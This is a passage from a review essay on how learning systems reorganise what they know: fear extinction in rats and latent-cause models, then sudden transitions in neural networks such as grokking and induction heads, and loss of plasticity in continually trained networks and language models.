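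The model explains spontaneous recovery by assuming that a past event adds to the prior probability of its cause in proportion to one divided by the time since the event. If one conditioning event happens on day 0 and one extinction event on day 1, their contributions on day 2 are 1/2 and 1, so the extinction cause is twice as probable. On day 31 they are 1/31 and 1/30, and the two causes are almost equally probable, so some of the fear returns. The model predicts that recovery is never complete, because the extinction event is always more recent. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge a few reports of apparently complete recovery, which their theory does not explain.

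Adding a cause changes the model's structure, and expectation failure triggers that change. But a defender of Fodor could again count every possible cause as part of the original model.

### Removing the shocks gradually

If large errors protect an old memory, removing the shocks gradually should allow it to change. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) tested this on rats that had learned to fear a tone from three pairings with a shock. A day later, every rat heard the tone 24 times. One group received no shocks. A second group received five shocks, on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so that they became less frequent. A control group also received five, but on trials 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so that they became more frequent. No group received shocks on the last nine trials.

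The rats in one experiment heard the tone again after 30 days. Those in another experiment first received two shocks without any tone, and heard the tone a day later. The table shows the percentage of the tone's duration that they spent freezing:

| Schedule during extinction | Experiment 1: end of extinction | Experiment 1: 30 days later | Experiment 2: end of extinction | Experiment 2: after two shocks |
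|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shocks | 24 | 28 | 13 | 54 |
| Shocks become rarer | 30 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Shocks become more frequent | 27 | 34 | 23 | 56 |

The difference is modest after 30 days and much clearer after the two shocks. Both groups that received shocks had five of them, so the order must matter and not just the number. A correction (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2021, *Corrigendum*) removed one rat with no data for the 30-day test and left the main result unchanged. According to the original article, a full model would also have to represent how the frequency of shocks changes over time.

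In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the shocks weaker instead of rarer. After conditioning with shocks of 0.8 milliamperes, rats received shocks of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on successive days, and then heard the tone alone. Less fear came back than after ordinary extinction. Giving the same weaker shocks in a scrambled order, or going straight to 0.1, did not have this benefit. When the researchers moved the rats to a different box after conditioning, or waited three weeks before starting extinction, more fear came back after the gradual method than after the ordinary one. The new setting and the weaker shock together may have been surprising enough to suggest a new cause. Most groups had only eight rats, and in three of the six experiments the benefit was statistically significant in just one of the two tests for returning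 fear.

There is less evidence from people. *The effect of gradual extinction training on the renewal* describes an attempt to repeat the result with volunteers by measuring changes in their skin's electrical response to a cue. It was inconclusive because the gradual group still showed fear at the end of extinction, so there was no lost fear that could return.

A different theory of what animals store also fits many of these results. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, argue that an animal remembers how often a cue came before a reward, and works out from this how likely a reward is after the cue:

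P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

During extinction, P(reward) falls to zero, and the prediction falls with it. But P(cue before reward) doesn't change, because an animal can update it only when a reward arrives. On this theory the memory survives extinction without any second cause, and only a reward that comes without the cue can erase it.

To test the theories against each other, Jeong and colleagues taught mice that tones A and B were each followed by sugar water half the time. The mice then had five daily sessions of tone A without reward, followed by sessions of only tone B, which still brought sugar water half the time. Latent-cause models predict that these later rewards would not weaken the memory of A, because the mice had already attributed A's missing rewards to a new cause. The researchers then presented B without reward too, before pairing both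 tones with rewards again. The mice relearned A significantly more slowly than B, so the rewards that followed B seem to have weakened the memory of A days after the mice had stopped responding to it. In a related experiment, suppressing dopamine neurons at the moment of reward prevented this weakening.

This is a serious problem for the latent-cause explanation of extinction. It also makes it less clear what gradual extinction does. Jeong and colleagues suggest that gradual extinction may lower an animal's estimate of how often shocks occur, or how strong they are, and leave its memory of the tone intact. Both accounts are consistent with the animal freezing less a month later.

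### A network that can revise either of two parts

Researchers have to infer a rat's expectations from its behaviour and neural activity, but they can read a small network's parameters directly. Barak and Loewenstein trained networks on pairs of images of shapes on a three-by-three grid. The images varied in the shade, number, size, arrangement and type of their shapes. In the main experiment, the shapes were always larger in the right-hand image than in the left-hand one, by a fraction α of the greatest possible difference. The other features were the same within a pair and varied at random between pairs. After training, the network had to judge whether new pairs were in the right order.

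Each network had two modules. The representational module, a small image-processing network, turned each image into a single number, Z. The relational module was just one adjustable number, θ, the expected difference between the two values of Z. Writing ΔZ for the actual difference, right minus left, the error to minimise was

(ΔZ − θ)²

This has a useless solution, in which every image gets the value zero and θ is zero too. To rule it out, Barak and Loewenstein added a second term:

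loss = (ΔZ − θ)² + λ(ΔZ² + θ² − r²)²

With λ = 4 and r² = 0.1, the loss is zero only if ΔZ and θ are both about 0.22 or both about −0.22. In the positive solution, Z measures how large the shapes are and θ encodes an increase. In the negative one, Z measures how small they are and θ encodes a decrease. Both solutions give the same answers, and which one a network reaches depends on its random starting weights.

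After 160 pairs the experimenters reversed the rule, so the shapes now shrank from left to right by the same amount. In a network with the positive solution, ΔZ immediately became negative while θ stayed positive, and the network got almost every pair wrong. ΔZ and θ could be made to agree again in two ways. θ could become negative, so that the network encoded a decrease in size, or the representational module could change until Z measured smallness, leaving the expected increase, θ, unchanged.

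After another 160 pairs, the networks were almost perfectly accurate again, but which module had changed depended on how much the images differed. When the difference was small (α = 0.2), the typical network changed θ. When it was large (α = 0.8), the typical network changed its representation of the images instead. Over 100 networks for each value of α, the more common change switched from θ to the representation at α = 0.34 ± 0.02. The test scores alone would not have shown which module had changed.

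A simpler model explains why. Replace each image by a number x that gives the size of its shapes, and the representational module by a single weight w, so that Z = wx and ΔZ = wα. Leaving out the second term of the loss and a constant factor, gradient descent gives

rate of change of ΔZ = −α²(ΔZ − θ)

rate of change of θ = ΔZ − θ

The α² appears because a larger difference between the images makes the correction to w larger, and also makes each change in w count for more. The two numbers approach each other and meet at

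ΔZ = θ = (α²θ₀ + ΔZ₀) / (α² + 1)

where θ₀ and ΔZ₀ are their values just after the reversal, 0.22 and −0.22. If α = 0.5 they meet at about −0.13, so θ has changed its sign. If α = 2 they meet at about +0.13, so ΔZ has changed back. The second term of the loss then pushes both numbers out to −0.22 or +0.22. In this model the switch comes at α = 1, so the value of 0.34 belongs to the particular image networks and not to learning in general.

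If the differences before and after the reversal are unequal, the image networks tend to change their representations when the product of the two sizes exceeds about 0.12 (0.34²). An intermediate training step can therefore influence what they change. Going straight from a difference of 0.5 to −0.5 gives a product of 0.25, so the network should change its representation. If it first trains on a difference of 0.2, the reversal runs from 0.2 to −0.5, the product is 0.10, and the network should change the expected relation θ instead. Barak and Loewenstein tested many such sequences, with 50 networks for each. As predicted, small intermediate differences raised the switch point, which made networks more likely to revise the expected relation, and large ones lowered it.

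Barak and Loewenstein wanted to explain why, in several experiments, moderate violations changed people's expectations more than small ones did, but extreme violations changed them less. Psychologists have attributed this to special mechanisms that protect a belief by discounting the evidence against it. The networks have no such mechanism, but one module changes faster than the other, which accounts for the drop at extreme violations. The model's predictions have yet to be tested on people.

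Even the networks that took the representational route probably kept their representational frame. Largeness and smallness are the same scale with the sign reversed, so flipping the signs of the weights in the representational module's last layer would be enough to turn one into the other.

### How the old expectation survives

In both the latent-cause model and the network, an old expectation can survive a large violation, but for different reasons. In the latent-cause model, the response depends on the size of the prediction error. In the network, that error is about the same just after the reversal whether α is 0.2 or 0.8, because training has already brought ΔZ and θ to about 0.22 in both cases. The two cases differ in how distinct the images are, and therefore in how fast the representational module changes. A "large violation" in the network is thus a large difference in the world,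 not a larger prediction error.

A learner with latent causes keeps its old link and adds a new one, so it can respond correctly almost at once if the old conditions return. The network, however, has only one Z and one θ, so a representational change keeps its expectation but loses the encoding that made the expectation true. If the original rule then came back, ΔZ and θ would again have opposite signs, and the network would fail until it had retrained.

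They do agree that a gradual change makes the learner more likely to revise the old expectation itself, instead of attributing the evidence to a new cause or forming a new encoding to accommodate it. A series of mild contradictions might therefore work better than a single large one for changing what a system has learned. The rat experiments support this for behaviour, though Jeong and colleagues' reservation about memory still applies.

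### Reorganisation after success

Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a developmental psychologist, argued that children reorganise what they know even when nothing has gone wrong, a process she called representational redescription. McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, illustrates it with her example of French-speaking children. In French, "un mouchoir" can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". Children first learn to use the phrase correctly without explicitly grasping its two meanings. Later, some of them say "un de mouchoir" when they mean exactly one, which is wrong but distinguishes the two meanings. Eventually they drop the extra word. They then talk as they did at first, but in Karmiloff-Smith's view their knowledge has taken a different form, which they could become conscious of and use in planning what to say.

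The mistake in the middle appears after the child has mastered the phrase, so correcting errors would not produce it. Karmiloff-Smith held that success drives the process, since a child can reflect on a skill only once it works reliably. Ordinary gradient descent has no counterpart to this stage, as it changes a network little once the error is close to zero. Long training can even make a network worse at learning new tasks.

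McClelland presented a network that learned to predict which way a balance scale would tip. Like children's predictions, the network's at first depended only on the number of weights on each side, and later also on their distance from the centre. In 1987 Annette Karmiloff-Smith told him in person that he had dealt with implicit knowledge, which was perhaps part of the problem, but not with redescription. In 1993 she and the philosopher Andy Clark wrote that redescription in people starts from the kind of representations at which a network's learning ends.

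McClelland now thinks they were right about standard networks, which do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge. He describes work with Andrew Lampinen that offers a partial answer. The two used a pattern of activity to specify the weights of a second network that plays a game, so the pattern describes what that network knows. Another network can then transform the description. It learned, for instance, to turn winning strategies into losing ones, and could do so even for games on which it had not practised this. But Lampinen decided that the system should redescribe its strategies and trained it to do so, whereas in Karmiloff-Smith's account the child starts the process herself.

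## Can gradual weight updates produce a sudden reorganisation?

Gradient descent can leave a network's performance flat for a long time and then improve it quickly, even in networks so simple that we can solve the equations for their learning exactly. Gradual learning might therefore explain why a rat's prefrontal activity changes within a few trials when it catches on to a new rule. It might also explain human insight, which many psychologists have assumed involves something else.

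### Two weights that depend on each other

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight p, and the output multiplies the result by a weight q, so the response to an input of 1 has the strength a = pq. If the correct strength is s, gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights at the rates

dp/dt = q(s − a)/T

dq/dt = p(s − a)/T

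where T is a time scale that gets longer as the steps get smaller. Each weight's rate of change contains the other weight as a factor, so while both are tiny, neither can grow fast. If p and q start out equal, their product changes at the rate

da/dt = (2/T)a(s − a)

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, derived this equation and solved it. The time that a takes to get from a₀ to a₁ is

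t = (T/2s) × ln[a₁(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a₁))]

The table gives the results for s = 1. It also includes a network without a hidden layer, whose single weight w follows dw/dt = (s − w)/T.

| Network | Starting strength | Wait to reach 10% | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hidden unit | 0.001 | 2.4T | 2.2T |
| With a hidden unit | 0.000001 | 5.8T | 2.2T |
| Without a hidden unit | 0 | 0.1T | 2.2T |

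The rise is no faster with a hidden unit than without one. It looks sudden only because so little changes before it, and each tenfold reduction in the starting strength delays the rise by about 1.15T.

The error is largest during the plateau, when the weights change most slowly. The plateau ends because the weights have grown, not because failures have accumulated.

Real networks have many inputs and outputs. Saxe and colleagues showed that if the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are suitably aligned, the task splits into separate patterns. Each pattern links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs with its own strength s, and the network learns each one according to the equation above. Learning a pattern takes time roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong patterns first, and its error can fall in a series of steps. In simulations with 32 inputs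 and 1,000 output features, the formula was a reasonable approximation for networks that started from small random weights. It also worked for a network with a nonlinear hidden layer, though Saxe and colleagues expected this to depend on the problem.

None of this requires a new representational frame. Adding a hidden layer to a linear network doesn't let it compute any new functions, and in the one-unit example the hidden unit responds to the same thing throughout, only more strongly. The training is still not "lazy", because the output's sensitivity to each weight grows enormously.

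### A colour cue that nobody mentioned

*Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) compared this kind of learning with human insight. In the experiment, 99 people watched clouds of moving orange or purple dots and learned from feedback which of two keys to press. At first only the direction of movement mattered, and the colours were random. On the hardest trials, only 5% of the dots moved together, and people chose the right key about 60% of the time. Then, without telling the participants, the experimenters paired each colour with one of the keys. The old strategy worked as well as before, but anyone who noticed the pairing could now answer the hard trials easily.

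To find sudden switches, Löwe and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials. They counted a switch as sudden if the curve was steeper than those of all 20 control participants, for whom the colours stayed random. By this measure, 49 of the 99 people switched suddenly, often within a few trials. Afterwards, 39 of these 49 said they had used the colours.

The 99 networks were about as simple as networks can be. Each had one input for motion, xₘ, and one for colour, x꜀, and computed

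output = gₘwₘxₘ + g꜀w꜀x꜀

The sign of the output was the network's answer. The network learned both the weights w and the "gates" g by gradient descent, with a little random noise in every update. The training error included a penalty of λ(|gₘ| + |g꜀|), which pushes the gate of any useless input towards zero. Löwe and colleagues adjusted each network's motion signal so that, before the colour rule began, the network was as accurate as one of the people.

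| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden switches | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
| Accuracy on the hardest trials, just before and after the switch | 62%, then 83% | 66%, then 86% |
| Average delay after the colour rule began | 130 trials | 175 trials |
| Standard deviation of the delay | 95 trials | 105 trials |

The near-equal numbers of switches are less impressive than they look, because the proportion of networks that switched depended on the amount of noise in their updates. Without noise, none switched suddenly, and with somewhat more noise than in the main experiment, all of them did. The networks that switched were also matched to people who switched no more often than expected by chance. Löwe and colleagues also excluded 96 people who had not learned the motion task well enough, although earlier studies without this filter found similar switches.

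The networks do explain how learning can stay hidden. When the colour rule began, the colour gates were close to zero in all the networks, so colour had no visible effect on their answers. But the average size of the colour weight was already 1.2 in the networks that would later switch and 0.4 in the others. Löwe and colleagues call this "silent knowledge". The term slightly overstates what the weights held at that moment, since the colours had been random until then and there was nothing to learn about them. Noise had pushed the weight further from zero in some networks than in others. Real learning about the colours followed within about five trials, when the error began to push the colour gates of the future switchers much harder than before. Their accuracy changed only long afterwards.

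The update rule shows why the head start mattered. If we ignore the noise, the error pushes a closed colour gate open with a force proportional to 0.22 × |w꜀| × r, where 0.22 is the average size of the colour input and r is how far the network's output falls short of the correct value, 1 or −1. The penalty holds the gate shut with a force proportional to λ, which was 0.07. A network with a colour weight of 1.2 can therefore open its gate if r is above about 0.27, while one with a weight of 0.4 needs r to be above about 0.80. Once the gate starts to open, the gate and the weight speed up each other's growth, as p and q do. Löwe and colleagues tested the effect of the head start by giving 99 new networks the average weights of the successful ones, and the proportion that switched rose from 46.5% to 70.7%.

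The switch did not require a rise in errors, because motion predicted the right key just as well after the colour rule began as before it. Errors still played a part, since r is an ordinary prediction error, left over mostly from the hard trials. People may not need even these leftover errors to switch. Many switched in each of two other versions of the task that Löwe and colleagues ran. In one, with 61 participants, the motion on the hardest trials was completely random and instructions replaced the feedback. In the other, with 29 participants, the hardest trials appeared only from the sixth block onwards.

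This was re-weighting, because colour had its own input from the start and the network only had to give it more influence. It is less clear how often this happens in bigger networks. When Löwe and colleagues added a hidden layer of 48 units, only 18.2% of the networks showed a sudden, delayed switch. The type of penalty also matters. With a penalty on the squares of the gates, almost all the networks improved abruptly, and at similar times. They also did better at the task than the networks that resembled people.

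### Jumps without an error signal

*Sudden restructuring of memory representations in recurrent neural networks* (Howlett, 2025) found jumps in a model that does not compute errors. The model has ten neurons, each either +1 or −1, so the network has 1,024 possible states. A Hebbian rule, the classic model of learning by association, strengthens the connection between two neurons when their states match in a stored pattern and weakens it when they differ. From any starting state, the network updates its neurons repeatedly and may settle into one of its stored patterns.

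Howlett first stored 50 random patterns, then presented a new one up to 1,000 times and counted the starting states from which the network would settle into the new pattern. Every presentation changed the connections by the same amount, yet only 1.26% increased the count. Most of these increases were small, but a few were very large.

A neuron's next state depends only on whether its summed input is positive or negative, so a change in the connections has no effect until some sum crosses zero. That crossing can redirect a state that many others lead to, and those states then end up at the new pattern too. With only 1,024 states, the count had to change in whole steps, but Howlett also found abrupt jumps in networks of 100 and 1,000 neurons. The average over 100 runs looked smooth. Averaging could also hide jumps in people's learning, so a smooth learning curve for a group is poor evidence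 that any member learned smoothly.

### From memorising sums to computing them

Unlike the colour task and Howlett's model, grokking involves new features. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They trained one network on half of all the divisions modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. They presented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 3 comes between 2 and 4. The network got almost all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but barely did better than guessing on the rest until about step 100,000. Near step 1,000,000 it got almost all of those right as well.

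People often describe grokking as a sudden leap, partly because Power and colleagues plotted it on a logarithmic time axis. On a linear axis, the improvement would take up about nine-tenths of the run, so the long delay before it is more remarkable than its speed.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what replaces memorisation inside such a network. Their one-layer network learned to add modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. For a few whole numbers k, the network turns each number n into an angle of 360° × kn/113 and adds the angles. With k = 1, for example, 100 becomes 318.6° and 20 becomes 63.7°. The sum is 382.3°, which is the same direction as 22.3°, the angle for 7, and 7 is the correct answer to 100 + 20 modulo 113.

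A network has no direct way to add angles, so it stores their sines and cosines. Writing w for 2πk/113, it uses the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. From these it gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. With a single k the margin is tiny, because the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), at which point the right answer stands out clearly.

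The evidence for this account is unusually good. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, and removing everything else reduced its error by 70%. The reorganisation also counts as feature change, not just re-weighting, because the network starts with 113 unrelated symbols and ends with numbers arranged on circles, where sums are easy to read off.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could go back and measure how much the network had relied on them earlier in training. They found three phases:

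- Up to epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network memorised the examples and made no use of the five frequencies.
- From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, its error on unseen pairs stayed flat. But removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training pairs, so the new mechanism was gradually taking over work that memorisation had done.
- From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the network shed the memorised solution, and its error on unseen pairs suddenly dropped.

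So the network had largely built the new features before its performance visibly improved. Until the last phase, the memorised solution presumably still added misleading values to the outputs for unseen pairs, which hid what the new mechanism could do. Nanda and colleagues could measure the slow internal change behind this fast change in behaviour only because they already knew the finished mechanism, and forecasting such a change is much harder.

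### Why generalisation comes so late

The most influential explanation involves weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Varma and colleagues developed it in 2023, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks. A network can fit the training data by memorising the examples or by learning a general method for computing the answers. It learns to memorise quickly, but memorising requires larger weights as examples are added, while the general method does not. With enough data, the general method can therefore produce the same outputs with smaller weights, and weight decay slowly shifts the network towards it.

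Varma and colleagues confirmed two predictions of this account. If a network that has already generalised trains further on a small enough part of the data, memorising again becomes the more efficient method, and the network loses its ability to generalise. With an intermediate amount of data, the two methods are about equally efficient, and the network generalises only partly.

*Omnigrok* (2022) attributes the delay to the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit the training data in many ways, but networks predict new data well only when their weights are close to a particular overall size. A network that starts with large weights therefore fits its training data quickly, and its weights then drift slowly towards that size. *Omnigrok* also reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed a slightly unusual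 set-up.

*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) lists another explanation, in which the network moves from a "kernel" regime to feature learning. It first fits the examples by re-weighting its initial features (lazy training) and only later forms new ones (rich training). *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the transition as a simplification in which redundant internal structure collapses. These explanations and the earlier ones could all be true at once, because a network that replaces a lookup table with a short calculation will probably have smaller weights, new features and a simpler structure.

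Learning can be sudden even when there is no delay between memorising and generalising. When Nanda and colleagues gave their network enough data, its errors on seen and unseen pairs fell sharply together, though only after some epochs. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) shortened or removed the delay by restricting the architecture to fit the symmetries of modular addition, which left less room for memorising. A plausible explanation is that memorisation itself slows the learning of the rule, because once a network has the right answer to every training example, it has almost no error left to learn from.

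### Weight decay and the length of the delay

Weight decay also suggests a formula for how long the delay should last. With step size η and decay strength λ, it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. Let V be the sum of the squared weights. If nothing else acted on the weights, V would need about

ln(V₁/V₂) / (2ηλ)

steps to fall from V₁, its value when the network has memorised the data, to V₂, its value once the network generalises. With ηλ = 0.001, a tenfold reduction takes about 1,150 steps and a hundredfold reduction only twice as long. Doubling the weight decay halves both times.

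Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* that, under idealised assumptions, the real delay follows this pattern up to a constant factor. In 293 training runs, most on modular arithmetic, the delay was close to inversely proportional to both the weight decay and the step size. They could estimate the remaining delay with an average error of about 35% from measurements taken when a network had just memorised its data. They also trained networks on sparse parity, where the target is the product of a few inputs among many. The weights of these networks grew after they had fitted their training data and, as the theory predicts, none of the 15 runs showed a delay.

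However, the best-known example of grokking does not fit this explanation. Power and colleagues mention in an appendix that they trained that network without weight decay, so nothing in the formula would have pushed it towards smaller weights. Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking on modular addition without weight decay or a similar constraint. They mention a proposal by Thilak and colleagues that instabilities in the training procedure can have the same effect as weight decay, which might explain the difference.

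In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) extend the theory to shortcuts, such as recognising a waterbird by the water behind it. They want to know when a network will start to use the bird instead. They propose that shortcuts require larger weights than the real features, so weight decay gradually drives a network away from the shortcuts. They predict that a network will keep the shortcut under weak decay, abandon it after a delay under moderate decay, and fail to learn under strong decay.

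Their main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They gave each photograph a coloured border that matched its class in 95% of the training images, and then tested a small network on photographs without borders:

| Weight decay | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 (weak) | 58–69% |
| 0.05 to 0.3 (moderate) | 55–58% |
| 0.5 to 1 (strong) | 26–44% |

Strong decay did suppress learning. Contrary to the theory, however, the network relied on real features at least as much with weak decay as with moderate decay, and the delay was not inversely proportional to the weight decay. A larger network did perform best with moderate decay, reaching 69.8% against 60.0% with weak decay. On photographs of birds and of faces, more weight decay did not improve performance on the groups of images where relying on the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Truong and Truong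 attribute this to networks encoding the shortcut and the real features in ways that weight decay cannot separate.

The theory also contradicts itself on a central point. It defines the shortcut as the solution with larger weights, but Truong and Truong assume it has smaller weights when they argue that networks reach it first. If the shortcut did have smaller weights, weight decay would keep a network on it. For now, the account is useful for modular arithmetic but is still a conjecture elsewhere.

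### How language models learn to copy

Language models go through an abrupt transition early in training, when they form induction heads. If a text mentions someone called Marlow Finch and "Marlow" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that "Finch" comes next. This works even if the name never appeared in training, because the head copies whatever followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or a piece of one).

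This takes two attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Finch" carries the information that "Marlow" came just before. A head in a later layer searches for a token whose record matches the current token and copies what it finds.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied how this mechanism forms in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). One-layer models made only of attention never developed it, but models with two or more layers did, within a short period early in training. In the same period they became much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones, and their otherwise smooth training curves showed a small bump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that each token automatically carried information about the one before it, even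 one-layer models made the transition, and larger ones made it sooner than before.

That experiment suggests why the transition is abrupt. The copying head cannot find the right token until the records exist, and the records don't help with copying until some head reads them. The two parts therefore depend on each other much as p and q do, so one would expect a plateau. The analogy is loose, because knowing the previous token also helps with other predictions, and the first head may start to form for that reason.

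Induction heads are new features that come from changes to the weights, unlike any reorganisation that happens within a prompt.

### Whether failure sets off the change

In the latent-cause model of fear learning, a run of failed predictions can trigger a new memory. In the networks described here, the timing of the reorganisation depends instead on the size of the starting weights, the strength of weight decay, the amount of noise, or how long two parts take to become useful together.

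Grokking is the clearest example, because the network's failed predictions do not affect its weights. During the plateau, it answers the training examples correctly and makes mistakes only on pairs it is not trained on. Before a language model has induction heads, its mistakes on repeated names do increase the training loss, and so help determine the direction of the weight updates. But the model makes the same kind of mistake from the first step, so the mistakes alone do not explain when the heads form.

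The best evidence on the other side comes from the photographs with coloured borders. Truong and Truong varied how often the border matched the class, with moderate weight decay throughout:

| Training images with a matching border | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

With ten classes, guessing would achieve 10%. When the border was always right, the network learned nothing useful about the objects in 200 epochs, but when just 5% of the borders were wrong, it learned a good deal. Some failure of the shortcut therefore seems to have been necessary. This is also a difficulty for the norm-hierarchy account. When the border and the object both predict every label perfectly, weight decay should be able to determine which one the network uses, yet the network kept using the border. But the failures here are ordinary training examples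 whose labels the border does not predict. They indicate which features the network should learn, and nothing suggests that they have to accumulate before it reorganises.

A sudden change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence for a special mechanism, in animals as well as in networks. In the rats that stopped trusting a familiar rule, the reported early loss of steady neural firing fits a slow build-up at least as well as an abrupt decision to start again.

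## Why do trained networks become worse at forming new representations, and can this be reversed?

Gradient descent can build new features in a fresh network, but it often does this less well in a network that has already trained for a long time. Errors on a new task may then stay high while the features hardly change. This matters to anyone who wants to update a trained model instead of replacing it, and it counts against the idea that persistent failure leads a network to better representations.

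### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Loss of plasticity makes a network worse at learning new things. It can occur with or without catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new destroys what the network learned before, and forgetting can also occur without loss of plasticity.

A model with a single weight w predicts wx. If it learns y = x and then y = −x, w moves from 1 to −1 and the model forgets the first task, but it could relearn that task as fast as before. If the model instead predicts max(0, wx + b), with inputs between −1 and 1, earlier training could leave w at 1 and b at −2. Then wx + b is negative for every input, so the output is always zero. Small changes to w or b don't change the output, so the gradient is zero whatever the target is, and the model can't learn anything.

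Methods that reduce forgetting do not necessarily help with plasticity. Durstewitz and colleagues list several, including penalising large weight changes, freezing part of the network, and mixing old examples with new ones. The first two limit how far a network can change, so they may make new learning harder. But keeping old knowledge and learning new things are not simply opposites. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) describes transformers that had learned a search procedure and memorised some data, and then had to learn either a second procedure or more data. How well a part of the network learned and how well it kept old knowledge depended on different aspects of its role.

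Dohare and colleagues published the best-known demonstration of plasticity loss in *Nature* in 2024. One of their benchmarks, Continual ImageNet, uses 1,000 classes of photographs. According to *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025), each class has 600 training images and 100 test images, and each task is to tell two classes apart. The classes form 499,500 possible pairs, so a network can face thousands of new tasks that are about equally hard on average. If its accuracy falls over time, the cause must lie in the network. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) report in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* that Dohare and colleagues found the problem both in simple feedforward networks and in residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. In their experiments with handwritten digits, it began sooner in smaller networks. Abbas, Zhao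 and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that game-playing agents lost their ability to learn good strategies as they cycled through a series of Atari games.

### What may go wrong inside the network

One proposed cause is inactive units, as in the model stuck at zero. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input receives no correction, so the network can't revise that feature unless earlier layers happen to change the unit's inputs enough to reactivate it.

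Growing weights are another suspect. Many networks rescale each layer's activity to a standard size, so multiplying all the weights into a layer by c leaves the output unchanged. The gradient, however, becomes c times smaller, and the weights it has to turn in a new direction are c times larger. A step of plain gradient descent therefore changes their direction c² times less. If the weights have tripled, each step has a ninth of its former effect. (Optimisers that rescale the gradient, as most language-model training does, reduce this penalty to something closer to c.)

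A network may also have fewer independent directions of activity than it has units. If the activities of three units are always in the ratio 1:2:3, every weighted sum of them is a multiple of the first unit's activity, so the next layer receives one feature instead of three. Researchers measure this with the "effective rank", roughly the number of directions that carry a substantial share of the variation.

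Two recent studies find similar losses in related quantities. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues found that before a network fails on a new task, the error, as a function of the weights, loses most of the directions in which it had meaningful curvature. This leaves gradient descent little to follow. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) presents an optimiser, AdamO, that keeps the output sensitive to many independent directions in the input. In a preliminary test, it did so in a small transformer that learned to classify images whose pixels were repeatedly reshuffled.

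### Language models that have to learn Vietnamese

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained eight language models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters (excluding the table that stores a vector for each token), on ordinary text. Each model trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with five billion tokens of each language, and then started again with fresh English text. After each cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on five billion tokens of Vietnamese, and recorded how quickly its error fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the model.

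Practice with the other languages helped at first, but every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined from the first cycle onwards, and the one with 83 million parameters declined only after the seventh. Three of the models also trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages, and they declined too, so the decline does not require abrupt changes of task.

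The effect is small. At its best, the largest model's average error while learning Vietnamese was a little over 1.5% lower than after the first cycle, and the later decline is on a similar scale. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also had to smooth their data to find where the decline began. Their estimate is

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.827

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of five-billion-token tasks before learning starts to get worse. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters the formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That fits work by Springer and colleagues, who found that models of this size responded worse to further training once they had read more than about 2 trillion tokens. For 100 billion parameters it gives roughly 80 trillion tokens, but such a model is 300 times larger than any in the experiment,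 so this is little more than a guess.

None of the proposed causes explains the results alone. The 53-million-parameter model's weights grew over the first seven cycles, while its learning of Vietnamese was still improving. The 106-million-parameter model's average weight shrank from the eighth cycle to the twentieth, while its learning got worse. In each of these two models, nearly inactive units came to fill most of a single layer, over 95% of it in one model and almost 80% in the other. But the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity than either of them, and its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. Some attention heads came to spread their attention almost evenly over the text and others came to focus on very few tokens, but neither change was consistently related to the loss of plasticity.

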